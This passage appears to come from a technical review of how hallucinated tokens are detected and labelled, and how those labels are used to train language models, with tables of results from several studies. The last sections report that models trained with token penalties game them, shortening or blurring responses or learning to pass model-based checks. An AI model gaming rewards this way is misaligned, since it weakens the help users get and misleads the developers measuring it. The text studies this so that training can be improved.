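Token accuracy is not very informative, because more than 95% of the tokens are good. Average precision is a better measure because it summarises precision over all thresholds, and random scores would give less than 5%. By that measure, the detectors have clearly learned to locate bad tokens but are still far from reliable, even on the kinds of error they trained on. Token labels also improved the judgement of whole responses by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

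The evidence on natural errors is more limited. Three annotators checked 100 samples of descriptions by three other models and found a sentence-level false-negative rate of 8.7–10.5%. That check concentrated on missed errors, so it provides little evidence about false positives. In another test, the detector flagged only 25 of 800 image descriptions by GPT-4V, or 3%. Yu and colleagues had found obvious hallucinations in nearly half of GPT-4V's responses. The images and questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the detector misses many natural errors.

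The errors the detector did flag seem to have helped GPT-4V correct its descriptions. When given the flagged words, GPT-4V changed 21 of the 25 descriptions, and annotators judged 12 of these better, 7 equally good and 2 worse. Without the flagged words, it changed 15 and improved only 2.

Fu and colleagues also report that the detector makes human correction three times as fast. Three annotators corrected machine-written image descriptions and timed themselves. They took an average of 110.7 seconds when given only a verdict on the whole description and 32.8 seconds when given marked words. The speedup was similar for all three.

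But the annotators worked on different descriptions in the two conditions. Fu and colleagues also compared only the speed of the corrections, not their quality, although annotators cross-checked the results afterwards. Annotators may have saved some of the time by not checking the unmarked words, as the Dutch texts in the study by Sarti and colleagues suggest. If so, a new detector trained on labels from the faster corrections would learn to miss the hallucinations that the old detector missed.

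### How many human labels planting can save

Whitehead and colleagues train first on planted errors and then on human labels. To make the planted errors, they start from grounding data, which links phrases in a text to regions of an image. For the sentence "A woman holds a red umbrella", for instance, the data would link "a red umbrella" to the part of the photo that shows it.

Their program hides linked phrases and has T5, a small language model without access to the image, propose replacements. It blocks the original words so that T5 cannot restore them, then inserts most of the proposals and marks them as hallucinated. The texts do not need to be aligned because the position of each change is already known. However, some proposals are vaguer but still true, such as "an object" for the umbrella, so marking them as hallucinated produces false positives.

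Only a few phrases per response have links, so hallucinated words would otherwise be rare. To compensate, the program marks every word as hallucinated in half of the sentences that contain a planted error. This deliberately mislabels many correct words, which is easier to defend in a first stage that human labels will later correct.

The first stage used about 122,000 responses. For the second, Whitehead and colleagues used different amounts of the hand-labelled image descriptions from Gunjal and colleagues. Each cell below gives the span F1 without the first stage, then with it:

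| Base model | 500 hand-labelled responses | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 18.0% → 25.3% | 18.6% → 23.4% | 31.5% → 31.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 22.8% → 26.6% | 21.0% → 25.9% | 30.0% → 30.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 23.8% → 26.5% | 24.1% → 27.3% | 30.0% → 30.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 21.8% → 25.2% | 19.4% → 26.2% | 29.6% → 30.4% |

In every row, 500 human labels with the first stage beat 1,000 without it, so planting errors saves at least half the annotation at this scale. It does not come close to replacing 10,000 human labels, and it adds at most one point when they are available. Differences of that size may be noise, since two of the models without the first stage did about two points worse with 1,000 labels than with 500.

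When Whitehead and colleagues mixed the planted errors with the human labels instead of training on them first, LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion parameters scored 11.8%, 13.3% and 19.1% at the three sizes, worse than with no planted errors. Replacing random stretches of text instead of linked phrases also lowered the scores at every size, probably because many random stretches do not describe anything that the image could confirm or contradict.

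### Checking what a detector has learned

A high score on planted errors may mean only that the detector recognises the program's handiwork. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested this possibility with their detector for translations from Sinhala to English. On planted errors in new sentences, it reached a token F1 of 0.841. They then took away or replaced the Sinhala source:

| Condition | Token F1 |
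|---|---|
| Original source | 0.841 |
| Source swapped with that of another sentence | 0.314 |
| Source removed at test time | 0.295 |
| Detector trained and tested without any source | 0.622 |

The second row makes the detector look worse than it is, because the test still uses the old labels even though the wrong source supports almost none of the words. Correct translations give clearer evidence that the detector uses the source. It flagged 4.5% of them when they were paired with their own source and all of them when they were paired with a different one.

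But the last row shows that the planted errors can also be recognised from the English text alone. An unsuitable antonym or an awkward phrase may reveal that a program changed the sentence. Part of a detector's score can come from these signs, which a fluent natural hallucination will not have.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight systems. It flagged between 51 sentences (3.4%) for the best system and 433 (29%) for the worst. Nobody annotated these translations, so the share of correct flags is unknown. Every flag for the best system could be wrong, because the detector mistakenly flagged a larger share (4.5%) of correct reference translations.

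A false-alarm rate of 4.5% does little harm in the test data, where half the sentences contain an error. Suppose a good translation system hallucinates in 2% of its sentences and the detector catches every hallucination. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag the 20 hallucinations and about 44 correct sentences, so only 31% of its flags would be right. A detector trained on balanced data needs a new threshold before anyone uses it on output where errors are rare.

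### Using a mismatch with a reference as the label

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find outdated statements in summaries. When new information arrives, such as a higher death toll, the detector picks out words to replace and a diffusion language model fills in new ones. Such a model can write words in any order, so it can replace a few in the middle of a text and leave the rest unchanged.

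The training data is made by hiding parts of both the source document and a correct summary. The diffusion model then fills some of the gaps in the summary with only the damaged document as a source, so its words are plausible but often wrong. A word is labelled "correct" if it exactly matches the word at the same position in the correct summary. Filling the gaps doesn't shift word positions, so no alignment is needed. The loss ignores gaps that are still empty.

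This is the strictest version of the assumption behind edit-derived labels, since any difference from the reference counts as an error. If the model fills in "jacket" where the reference has "coat", the label is "incorrect", even if both words fit equally well. Zou and colleagues call a mismatch only a proxy for an unsupported statement. On new data, their detector found mismatched words with an F1 of 0.780 for dialogue summaries and 0.765 for summaries of news events, but these scores measure how well it predicts mismatches rather than how well it detects unsupported statements.

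They therefore tested whether the detector's choice of words leads to better repairs. In a control, the same summaries received the same number of replacements, but at random positions. AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a text, gave these results for dialogue summaries:

| Words to replace | Diffusion model fills them in | LLaMA fills them in |
|---|---|---|
| None (original draft) | 0.851 | 0.851 |
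| Random positions | 0.873 | 0.855 |
| Positions chosen by the detector | 0.879 | 0.862 |

The detector's positions did better than random positions with both models and led to fewer changes. But with the diffusion model, random positions achieved about 79% of the improvement, so most of that gain came from rewriting some part of the summary with access to the full document, regardless of which words the detector picked. With LLaMA, random positions accounted for about a third of a smaller gain. Zou and colleagues report no significance test for the random-position control, so it is only modest evidence for the labels.

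### From planted errors to natural ones

CH-Wang and colleagues tested transfer directly. They trained the same kind of detector on natural and on planted errors, then tested each on both. The scores are for judging whether a response contains any hallucination, not for locating it:

| Trained on → tested on | News summaries, F1 | Dialogue replies, F1 | Restaurant descriptions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
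| Natural → natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Planted → natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural → planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Planted → planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random guessing on natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All three detectors trained on planted errors did very well on other planted errors but scored 0.12 to 0.28 lower on natural ones. On natural errors, the detector for restaurant descriptions did no better than guessing at the best rate (last row), and the one for dialogue did only slightly better. The one for news summaries stayed well above guessing.

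The type of planted error explains some of this. In the dialogue and restaurant data, CH-Wang and colleagues changed the source instead of the response. If the source said a pub was called Clowns, they might delete its name, so a response mentioning Clowns was no longer supported. The response remained an ordinary sentence written by a person. In the news data, people had edited the summaries, but under different instructions from those for the natural errors. The news data also had fewer planted examples than natural ones.

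Their detectors also use the internal states of a language model. The model had generated the natural errors itself, but the planted errors were in text it was processing from another source. A detector that uses only the finished text does not depend on this difference and may transfer better from planted to natural errors. The translation detector by Zhou and colleagues supports this, since it was trained only on planted errors and still found natural ones reasonably well.

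CH-Wang and colleagues' best detectors trained on natural errors reached a span F1 of 0.55 for news, 0.81 for dialogue and 0.56 for restaurants. With at most a few thousand training examples per task, they scored higher than the study's professional annotator on news (0.40), the same on restaurants and slightly lower on dialogue (0.84). However, the detectors worked poorly on tasks they weren't trained on, so each new task may need its own examples.

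Planted errors seem best suited to a first stage of training, as in Whitehead and colleagues' work, and natural errors to the second stage and all testing. Corrections of a model's own responses can supply natural errors for training, even if the resulting labels are noisy.

### Letting a model mark the spans

A language model can also mark hallucinated spans without writing or receiving a correction. The PsiloQA dataset (2025) uses this method, as does the critic model in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, described earlier.

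Direct marking avoids several faults of comparison. The model can leave a synonym unmarked, mark a whole date instead of its fragments, and mark a false sentence even if the only correction needed is to insert "not". But it produces no replacement text to check, and any error the model misses becomes a false negative in the labels.

Language models have been worse at locating errors than at detecting them. In 2024, Whitehead and colleagues could not get reliable token labels from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. When they asked only whether each sentence contained a hallucination, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 74.6% for their own detector. Current models are much stronger, so the gap between locating and detecting errors may have narrowed or closed.

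HARPO (2026) directly measures what span labels add to training. Span F1 rose from 44.43% with a reward based only on the response as a whole to 50.38% with span supervision. This gain of about six points supports using span labels in general, but it does not favour one source of labels over another, because the comparison is with training that had no span labels.

### Comparing both kinds of label on the same texts

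Yang and colleagues compared edit-derived and direct labels on the same machine translation outputs with HJQE, and each of their models did much better on the kind of label it was trained on. But their labels cover all translation errors, and professional post-editors made the edits. None of the detector studies in this section makes the same comparison for hallucinations in corrected responses.

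Such an experiment would be straightforward. It could start from a few thousand responses that people have corrected in place, like those of Yu and colleagues, and proceed as follows:

1. Label every response in three ways: by comparing it with its correction, by having people mark it without seeing the correction, and by having a language model mark it under the same conditions.
2. Train the same detector on each set of labels, with several random starts to measure the noise.
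3. Have other annotators mark a separate set of natural responses, and test all three detectors on these marks.
4. Report the Matthews correlation for words and a span score with partial credit, along with the agreement between annotators as a realistic upper limit.

The test marks must not come from corrections, because that would give the first detector an unfair advantage. The evaluation should also report results by type of error, because comparison is likely to do well on wrong numbers and badly on missing negations.

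A fair comparison would also account for cost. If the corrections already exist, edit-derived labels cost almost nothing, so they could be the better choice even if they are somewhat less accurate. If a developer has to pay for new annotation, the same budget might buy five times as many directly marked responses as corrected ones, judging by the annotation times in *Correct Me If You Can*. The experiment should therefore include a fourth detector trained on that larger set.

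## Training reward models and language models on the labels

Developers can use word labels to train a language model in two ways. The simpler way is to weight the loss so that the marked words in each training pair count for more than the rest, but this uses only the responses in the dataset. The other is to train a reward model on the labels and use it to score the new responses that the language model writes during training. The reward model can score any response, but nobody has corrected the new ones, so it adds its own mistakes to those in the labels.

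### Giving corrected words more weight

Yu and colleagues argue that a word an annotator corrected reveals more about hallucination than a word the annotator left alone. Their dense DPO therefore replaces DPO's equally weighted sum of log-probabilities with a weighted average:

$$
\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in U} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log p_i\right], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|
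$$

Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of changed tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ given the preceding text. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. Dividing by $N$ prevents a response from gaining an advantage from its length. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

The rejected bicycle sentence has ten unchanged words and three changed ones. If each word is one token, $N = 10 + 5 \times 3 = 25$, and the weight is divided as follows:

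| Words in the rejected response | Hallucinated? | Marked? | Share of the weight in plain DPO | Share in dense DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man, two | Yes | Yes | 7.7% each | 20% each |
| jacket | No | Yes | 7.7% | 20% |
| bicycle | Yes | No | 7.7% | 4% |
| The other nine words | No | No | 7.7% each | 4% each |

The three false words together carry 44% of the weight, up from 23% in plain DPO, so the weighting helps here even though one mark in three is wrong. But it also makes the true word "jacket" count five times as much as the false word "bicycle".

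"Bicycle" also appears in the accepted response, where the loss makes it more probable. In plain DPO, this increase nearly cancels the decrease from the rejected response. In dense DPO, the accepted response has ten unchanged and six changed words, so $N$ is 40 and "bicycle" gets only 2.5% of the weight there. The loss therefore makes the word slightly less probable overall, but only because the corrector added a phrase about a shop. It has the same slight effect on every other word the two responses share, whether or not the word is true.

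### What the weighting added

Yu and colleagues trained Muffin in stages. They first fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images with short human answers, and then trained it on the corrections. Annotators checked the responses to 146 prompts, and the table shows the share with each kind of hallucination:

| Training | Any kind | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin before this training | 74.7% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
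| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 109, 95, 84 and 81 hallucinating responses out of 146. The corrections alone removed about eleven hallucinating responses, and the weighting removed three more. The standard error of each percentage is about four points, so the two-point drop from the weighting could easily be chance. With the weighting, errors in position became rarer and errors in number became more common.

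Yu and colleagues also report a rate of 52.1% with dense DPO and 54.2% with plain DPO on MMHal-Bench, an existing benchmark. The difference is two responses out of 96, and it isn't independent confirmation because those 96 prompts are among the 146. The two losses, as written, also differ in whether they divide by $N$, so even a real difference might not come from the extra weight on corrected words.

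Most of the benefit seems to come from having edited pairs at all. Yu and colleagues needed about ten times as many rankings of whole responses, taken from another project, to match the hallucination rate they got by training on 200 corrections. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. On a separate test of detailed image descriptions, the full method cut the share of descriptions that mention non-existent objects from 50.5% to 12.2%.

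### Rewarding new words and penalising old ones

*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the changed words in training without DPO. Its method, FIGA, starts from responses by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, that a reward model scored poorly. ChatGPT compared each response with a better reference answer, identified what was wrong, and revised the response with as few changes as possible, which produced 17,333 edited pairs. The revisions took an average of 39 edits, whereas turning Alpaca's responses into the reference answers would have taken 76.

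Let $A$ be the words that ChatGPT added or substituted, and $C$ the words that it deleted or replaced. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p_i + 0.5 \sum_{j \in C} \log p_j
$$

The first term raises the probability of the new words, and the second lowers the probability of the old ones. Words that appear in both responses contribute to neither term.

The second term has no lower limit. As $p_j$ approaches zero, $\log p_j$ keeps falling, so training can go on reducing the loss by suppressing a word that is already improbable. The unlikelihood loss in SALT, $-\log(1-p)$, flattens out in that range. Guo and colleagues were wary of this kind of instability and penalised a changed word only if the model had given it a probability above about 0.55. They also tested other rules:

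| Changed words that FIGA penalises | Average over seven tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| None | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Only those with a probability above 0.55 | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| Only those with a probability below 0.55 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| All | 28.1 | 24.0 |

Penalising every changed word made the model worse than before training. With the filter, the penalty raised the average across the seven benchmarks by only 0.7 points over rewards alone, although the TruthfulQA score rose by 5. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and is the closest of the seven to a measure of hallucination.

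This seems to contradict the results of Jiang and colleagues, who penalise improbable changed words most and still report gains. The likely explanation is that they use DPO, whose gradient shrinks once the model clearly favours the accepted response, whereas FIGA's loss has no such limit. Neither team tested the other's weighting rule in its own loss.

When Guo and colleagues trained on the reference answers instead of ChatGPT's revisions, the average fell to 31.1, which supports using edited pairs rather than independent ones. They also asked ChatGPT to pick out the important words in the revised responses. Without penalties, its labels gave averages of 31.4 and 31.6, compared with 34.2 for edit distance. The 2023 version of ChatGPT therefore produced less useful labels than edit distance did, though its task was to find words that affect quality in general, and current models may do much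 better.

### Hand-labelled segments without a second response

Gunjal and colleagues had annotators mark segments of image descriptions but not correct them, so they had no accepted response to compare with. Their fine-grained DPO treats each segment $s$ as its own training example. Let $r$ be the change in its log-probability since the start of training:

$$
r = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, \text{text before } s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, \text{text before } s)
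$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log\sigma(-\beta r)$ for an inaccurate one. Training therefore makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable, without needing corrected versions.

Annotators then judged how InstructBLIP, the vision-language model that Gunjal and colleagues trained, described 50 new images. When the model always chose the most probable next token, training raised the truthful share of the descriptive text from 71% to 83%. With random sampling, which usually produces more hallucinations, the share was 75%.

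The dataset also has a class for subjective analysis, such as a remark that a street looks lively. The results above come from training that ignored this class. When Gunjal and colleagues penalised it together with the inaccurate segments, the truthful share was 70% without random sampling and 58% with it, so the benefit disappeared. They suspect the penalty made responses longer. InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis, and a model trained to avoid this sentence may keep describing the image after it has no accurate details left to add.

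The same loss could use edit-derived labels, with the words the corrector kept treated as accurate segments. But the loss rewards these segments, so it would make any falsehood the corrector missed more probable.

### Scoring new responses with a reward model

Gunjal and colleagues also trained reward models on their labels. The simplest way to use one is to generate several responses with the unchanged language model and keep the one with the best score. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised InstructBLIP's truthful share to 82%, and choosing the best of 64 raised it to 87%. The same reward model raised the truthful share of two other vision-language models, one from 48% to 71% and the other from 81% to 83%. The drawback is that the language model has to generate 16 or 64 responses to produce one.

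Gunjal and colleagues' first reward model used only two classes, with analysis counted as accurate, and it gave very high scores to subjective analysis. Selecting responses by these scores would have favoured those that describe less of the image. They therefore used a model with analysis as a separate class.

### Learning a reward for each token from edits

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, train a reward model on edit-derived labels and use it to score every token that a language model writes. The name stands for token-level continuous reward. They start from ordinary preference data and proceed in four steps:

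1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and both responses, works out why people preferred the accepted one, and improves the rejected one with as few changes as possible.
2. A program aligns the rejected response with GPT-4's revision by Levenshtein distance. Words that GPT-4 deleted or replaced become negative, words that it added or substituted become positive, and all others become neutral.
3. A discriminator, here a classifier built on the language model Llama-2-7B, learns to predict 0 for negative tokens, 1 for positive ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. It sees the prompt and the text up to the token.
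4. The language model writes new responses. Each token $t$ earns the reward $r_t = 2D_t - 1$, where $D_t$ is the discriminator's output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to earn more.

The reward has a simple meaning if the discriminator is well fitted. Suppose that in a given context a token is positive with probability $q$ and negative with probability $n$. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when $D$ equals the average label, so

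$$
D = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q - n), \qquad r = 2D - 1 = q - n
$$

A token's reward is therefore the probability that the editor would add it minus the probability that the editor would remove it. If the editor, GPT-4, removes a token in 60% of similar cases and adds it in 10%, the token's reward is −0.5.

Yoon and colleagues trained on conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and also chose between pairs of answers to 805 questions from AlpacaEval:

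| Training method | MT-Bench score | TLCR's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.90 | 84.9% |
| DPO | 4.33 | 80.1% |
| FIGA | 4.35 | 77.3% |
| PPO, one reward per response | 4.68 | 77.2% |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from GPT-4's edited pairs | 4.21 | – |
| ReMax, a simpler alternative to PPO, one reward per response | 4.76 | 66.7% |
| TLCR with fixed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 | 4.89 | 60.8% |
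| TLCR | 5.04 | – |

Five people also compared four of these models' responses to 100 prompts and chose TLCR's as the best 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

GPT-4's edits alone don't explain the improvement. In the fifth row, a whole-response reward model trained on the edited pairs did worse than one trained on the original pairs. In RLHF-V, however, plain DPO on edited pairs brought most of the gain. One possible reason is that DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas a reward model for PPO must compare responses that differ in many ways, and pairs that differ in a few words provide little training for that.

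These results concern general preference, and none of the tests isolates hallucination. In the published examples, the discriminator gives low scores to "Elon Musk" as the head of the food company Mars and to part of the year in another answer. It also gives a low score to the spelling "samoosa" for samosa, which is not a false claim. Yoon and colleagues report that the discriminator classified 81.4% of tokens correctly, but the test labels came from the same GPT-4 procedure, so the figure measures how well the discriminator predicts GPT-4's edits.

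The discriminator also has no access to the facts unless the prompt contains them. In the museum example, it could identify "nine" as wrong if the prompt included the notice. Otherwise it would need to have learned the opening hours in training.

RLMEC, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, likewise has a language model revise responses with minimal edits to locate the tokens that need to change. Yoon and colleagues argue that its reward model is inadequate and that RLMEC therefore relies heavily on regularisation, which restricts how far training can move the language model. They did not include RLMEC in their experiments, so their results don't test this criticism.

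### Taking the marks from an evaluator

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) targets unsupported claims directly, without using corrections. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a language model writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average and adjusts all the response's tokens in the same direction. Like ordinary DPO, it therefore penalises correct words along with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, on average only 2.8% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, but almost 95% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one response with a hallucination.

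In BALTO, a larger language model acts as evaluator during training. It extracts the factual claims from each new response, checks them against the reference documents, and narrows each unsupported claim down to the words responsible. For the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks only "11.4%" if that is the error. If a response has $N^-$ hallucinated tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the training signal for each token is

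$$
A_t = \begin{cases}
-1 & \text{if the token is hallucinated}\\
N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim}\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

In a response with 2 hallucinated tokens and 40 supported ones, each hallucinated token gets −1 and each supported token gets 0.05, so the total is zero. A response without hallucinations gets no signal, so the model gains nothing by padding it with safe facts.

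Li and colleagues had people check the evaluator on 90 responses. It found 88.8% of the claims and recognised 92.4% of the hallucinated ones, but 18.7% of the claims it judged hallucinated were not. Within correctly identified claims, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were hallucinated, and it marked 89.8% of the hallucinated tokens. If these rates can be multiplied together, about 77% of the penalised tokens are hallucinated and about 74% of the hallucinated tokens are penalised. No study has measured these rates for hallucination labels derived from edits.

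BALTO produced the highest share of responses without hallucinations on three benchmarks and with two sizes of model. A model-based pipeline measured this share, so the models could partly have learned to pass such checks. Two other results do not depend on the evaluator used in training. Accuracy on questions with known answers rose from 70.6% to 80.2% for Qwen3-8B, and a separate judge model preferred BALTO's responses to those of competing reinforcement learning methods in 11 of 12 comparisons.

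### Training a detector and keeping the changes

A language model can also improve by learning to detect errors, without any reward for what it writes. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) present one such method, TOPL, in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*. They attach a classifier to an intermediate layer of a language model and train it to label each token as correct or incorrect. This training changes only the classifier and some small matrices added to the model. They then discard the classifier, merge the matrices into the model and let it write as usual.

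For summaries, the labels come from planted errors rather than corrections. The FAVA dataset contains model-written texts with deliberate changes that imitate hallucinations. Huang and colleagues used the same data for several other methods and tested the models on 11 other sets of documents. A separate model scored how well each document supported the sentences of its summary, from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
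|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Detector training that changes all layers (TLDR) | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| Penalties for incorrect tokens (unlikelihood) | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Supervised training | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Classifier with one label per summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the new matrices learn to detect internal states associated with incorrect tokens and shift the model away from them. When the researchers reversed this shift, the summaries became less factual, which supports the explanation but does not prove it.

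For machine translation, Huang and colleagues used the edit-derived word tags of MLQE-PE. They trained on the same four language pairs as the earlier comparisons with human marking, which found many false positives among these tags. TOPL still scored 0.930 for translation quality on new texts, compared with 0.919 for supervised training and 0.897 for direct penalties on the BAD words. The quality score also covers fluency, so labels that reflect a post-editor's taste may still help to raise it, and a test of hallucinations alone could give different results.

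Part of the improvement in the translation experiment may not come from the tags. That experiment used only Qwen3-8B. When Huang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with random labels, Llama and Gemma got much worse, but Qwen3-8B still did better than before training. Tests of edit-derived labels on Qwen models should therefore include a run with shuffled labels.

### What wrong labels teach a model

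In the bicycle pair, training on the false positive makes "jacket" less probable and "coat" more probable, although the image shows a jacket. One such pair does little harm, but if the corrector often replaces "jacket" with "coat", the error recurs throughout the dataset and the model learns the corrector's vocabulary.

The formula for TLCR's reward shows why more data does not solve this. If the corrector replaces "jacket" in 30% of cases regardless of what the image shows, and never adds it, the word gets a reward of −0.3. A false number that the corrector replaces only 30% of the time also gets −0.3. Training therefore penalizes both equally, though only the penalty on the false number makes the text more accurate.

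Li and colleagues measured the damage by adding random label errors to BALTO. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. Informativeness measures how well a response preserves the information in the untrained model's response, which counts as 100 by definition, and the combined score multiplies the two measures:

| Training | Responses without hallucinations | Informativeness | Combined score |
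|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 100 | 34.6 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, 20% of the hallucinated tokens left unmarked | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| BALTO, 20% of the supported tokens marked as hallucinated | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| BALTO, every word of an unsupported claim penalised | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

False positives did far more damage than false negatives at the same rate, but there were also many more of them. Suppose a response has 14 hallucinated tokens and 200 supported ones. Missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens changes about 3 labels, while mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens changes 40, after which only about a quarter of the penalised tokens are hallucinated. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

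The experiment does show what a realistic rate of false positives could do, since the tags derived from edits to HJQE's German translations wrongly marked at least as large a share of the correct words. Corrections made in place should wrongly mark far fewer. The errors in this experiment were random, whereas a corrector's habits affect the same words repeatedly and may do more harm at the same error rate.

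Penalising the whole claim lowered both accuracy and informativeness (last row of the table), because most words in an unsupported claim are usually harmless. Labelling whole sentences to avoid boundary problems could have the same effect.

The effect of a false negative depends on the loss. A falsehood may survive in both responses, or the corrector may introduce it, as with the tower's eight floors in the earlier example:

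| Method | Falsehood that stays unmarked | Falsehood that the corrector introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Dense DPO | Nearly no effect, since it is in both responses | Rewarded with five times the normal weight |
| FIGA | Ignored | Rewarded |
| SALT | Rewarded as a kept word | Rewarded |
| TLCR | Reward close to zero | Rewarded |
| Fine-grained DPO on hand-labelled segments | Rewarded as accurate | No corrector |
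| BALTO | Rewarded if the evaluator accepts the claim | No corrector |

When the labels miss an error, FIGA and TLCR mostly just fail to train against it, but a bad replacement teaches the model something false. With these methods, checking the accepted response for new errors is therefore a better use of limited time than searching for every old one. Giving the kept words a small reward lowered FIGA's average from 34.9 to 33.0, which suggests that it is better to ignore them. Overlooked falsehoods among those words may be one reason, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

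### Penalties and the temptation to say less

A model that only loses reward for bad words can avoid the loss by writing less. When Yoon and colleagues removed the positive rewards from TLCR, responses became shorter. When they removed the negative rewards instead, responses became longer because each additional positive token added reward. In both cases the model also drifted far from its starting point and its text became less natural.

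False positives can create the same incentive. If a reward model gives correct words an average reward of −0.05, a correct 100-word response loses 5 points and a 50-word one loses 2.5. Positive rewards for replacement words can offset this, but developers should check that the average reward for ordinary correct text is close to zero.

Li and colleagues tested the balance on the financial questions. Removing the reward for supported tokens lowered the share of responses free of hallucinations from 92.5% to 78.2% and informativeness from 57.9 to 36.1. A fixed reward of 1 for each supported token raised informativeness to 77.4 but lowered the share of hallucination-free responses to 49.6%. Halving or doubling BALTO's balanced reward also lowered the combined score.

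A model can also avoid penalties by being vague. After fine-grained DPO, Gunjal and colleagues saw hints that image descriptions had become slightly more generic and less precise. In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 rated RLHF-V lower than Muffin for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) but higher for conversation (93.1 against 89.3). Measuring hallucination alone would not detect such losses.

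On BALTO's own combined score, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 57.1 before training to 37.3 afterwards on the financial questions. BALTO still scored higher than the other training methods, but the untrained model scored highest. The comparison favours the untrained model, because its own responses define full informativeness and 43% of them contained hallucinations. Some of the information lost in training may therefore have been false.
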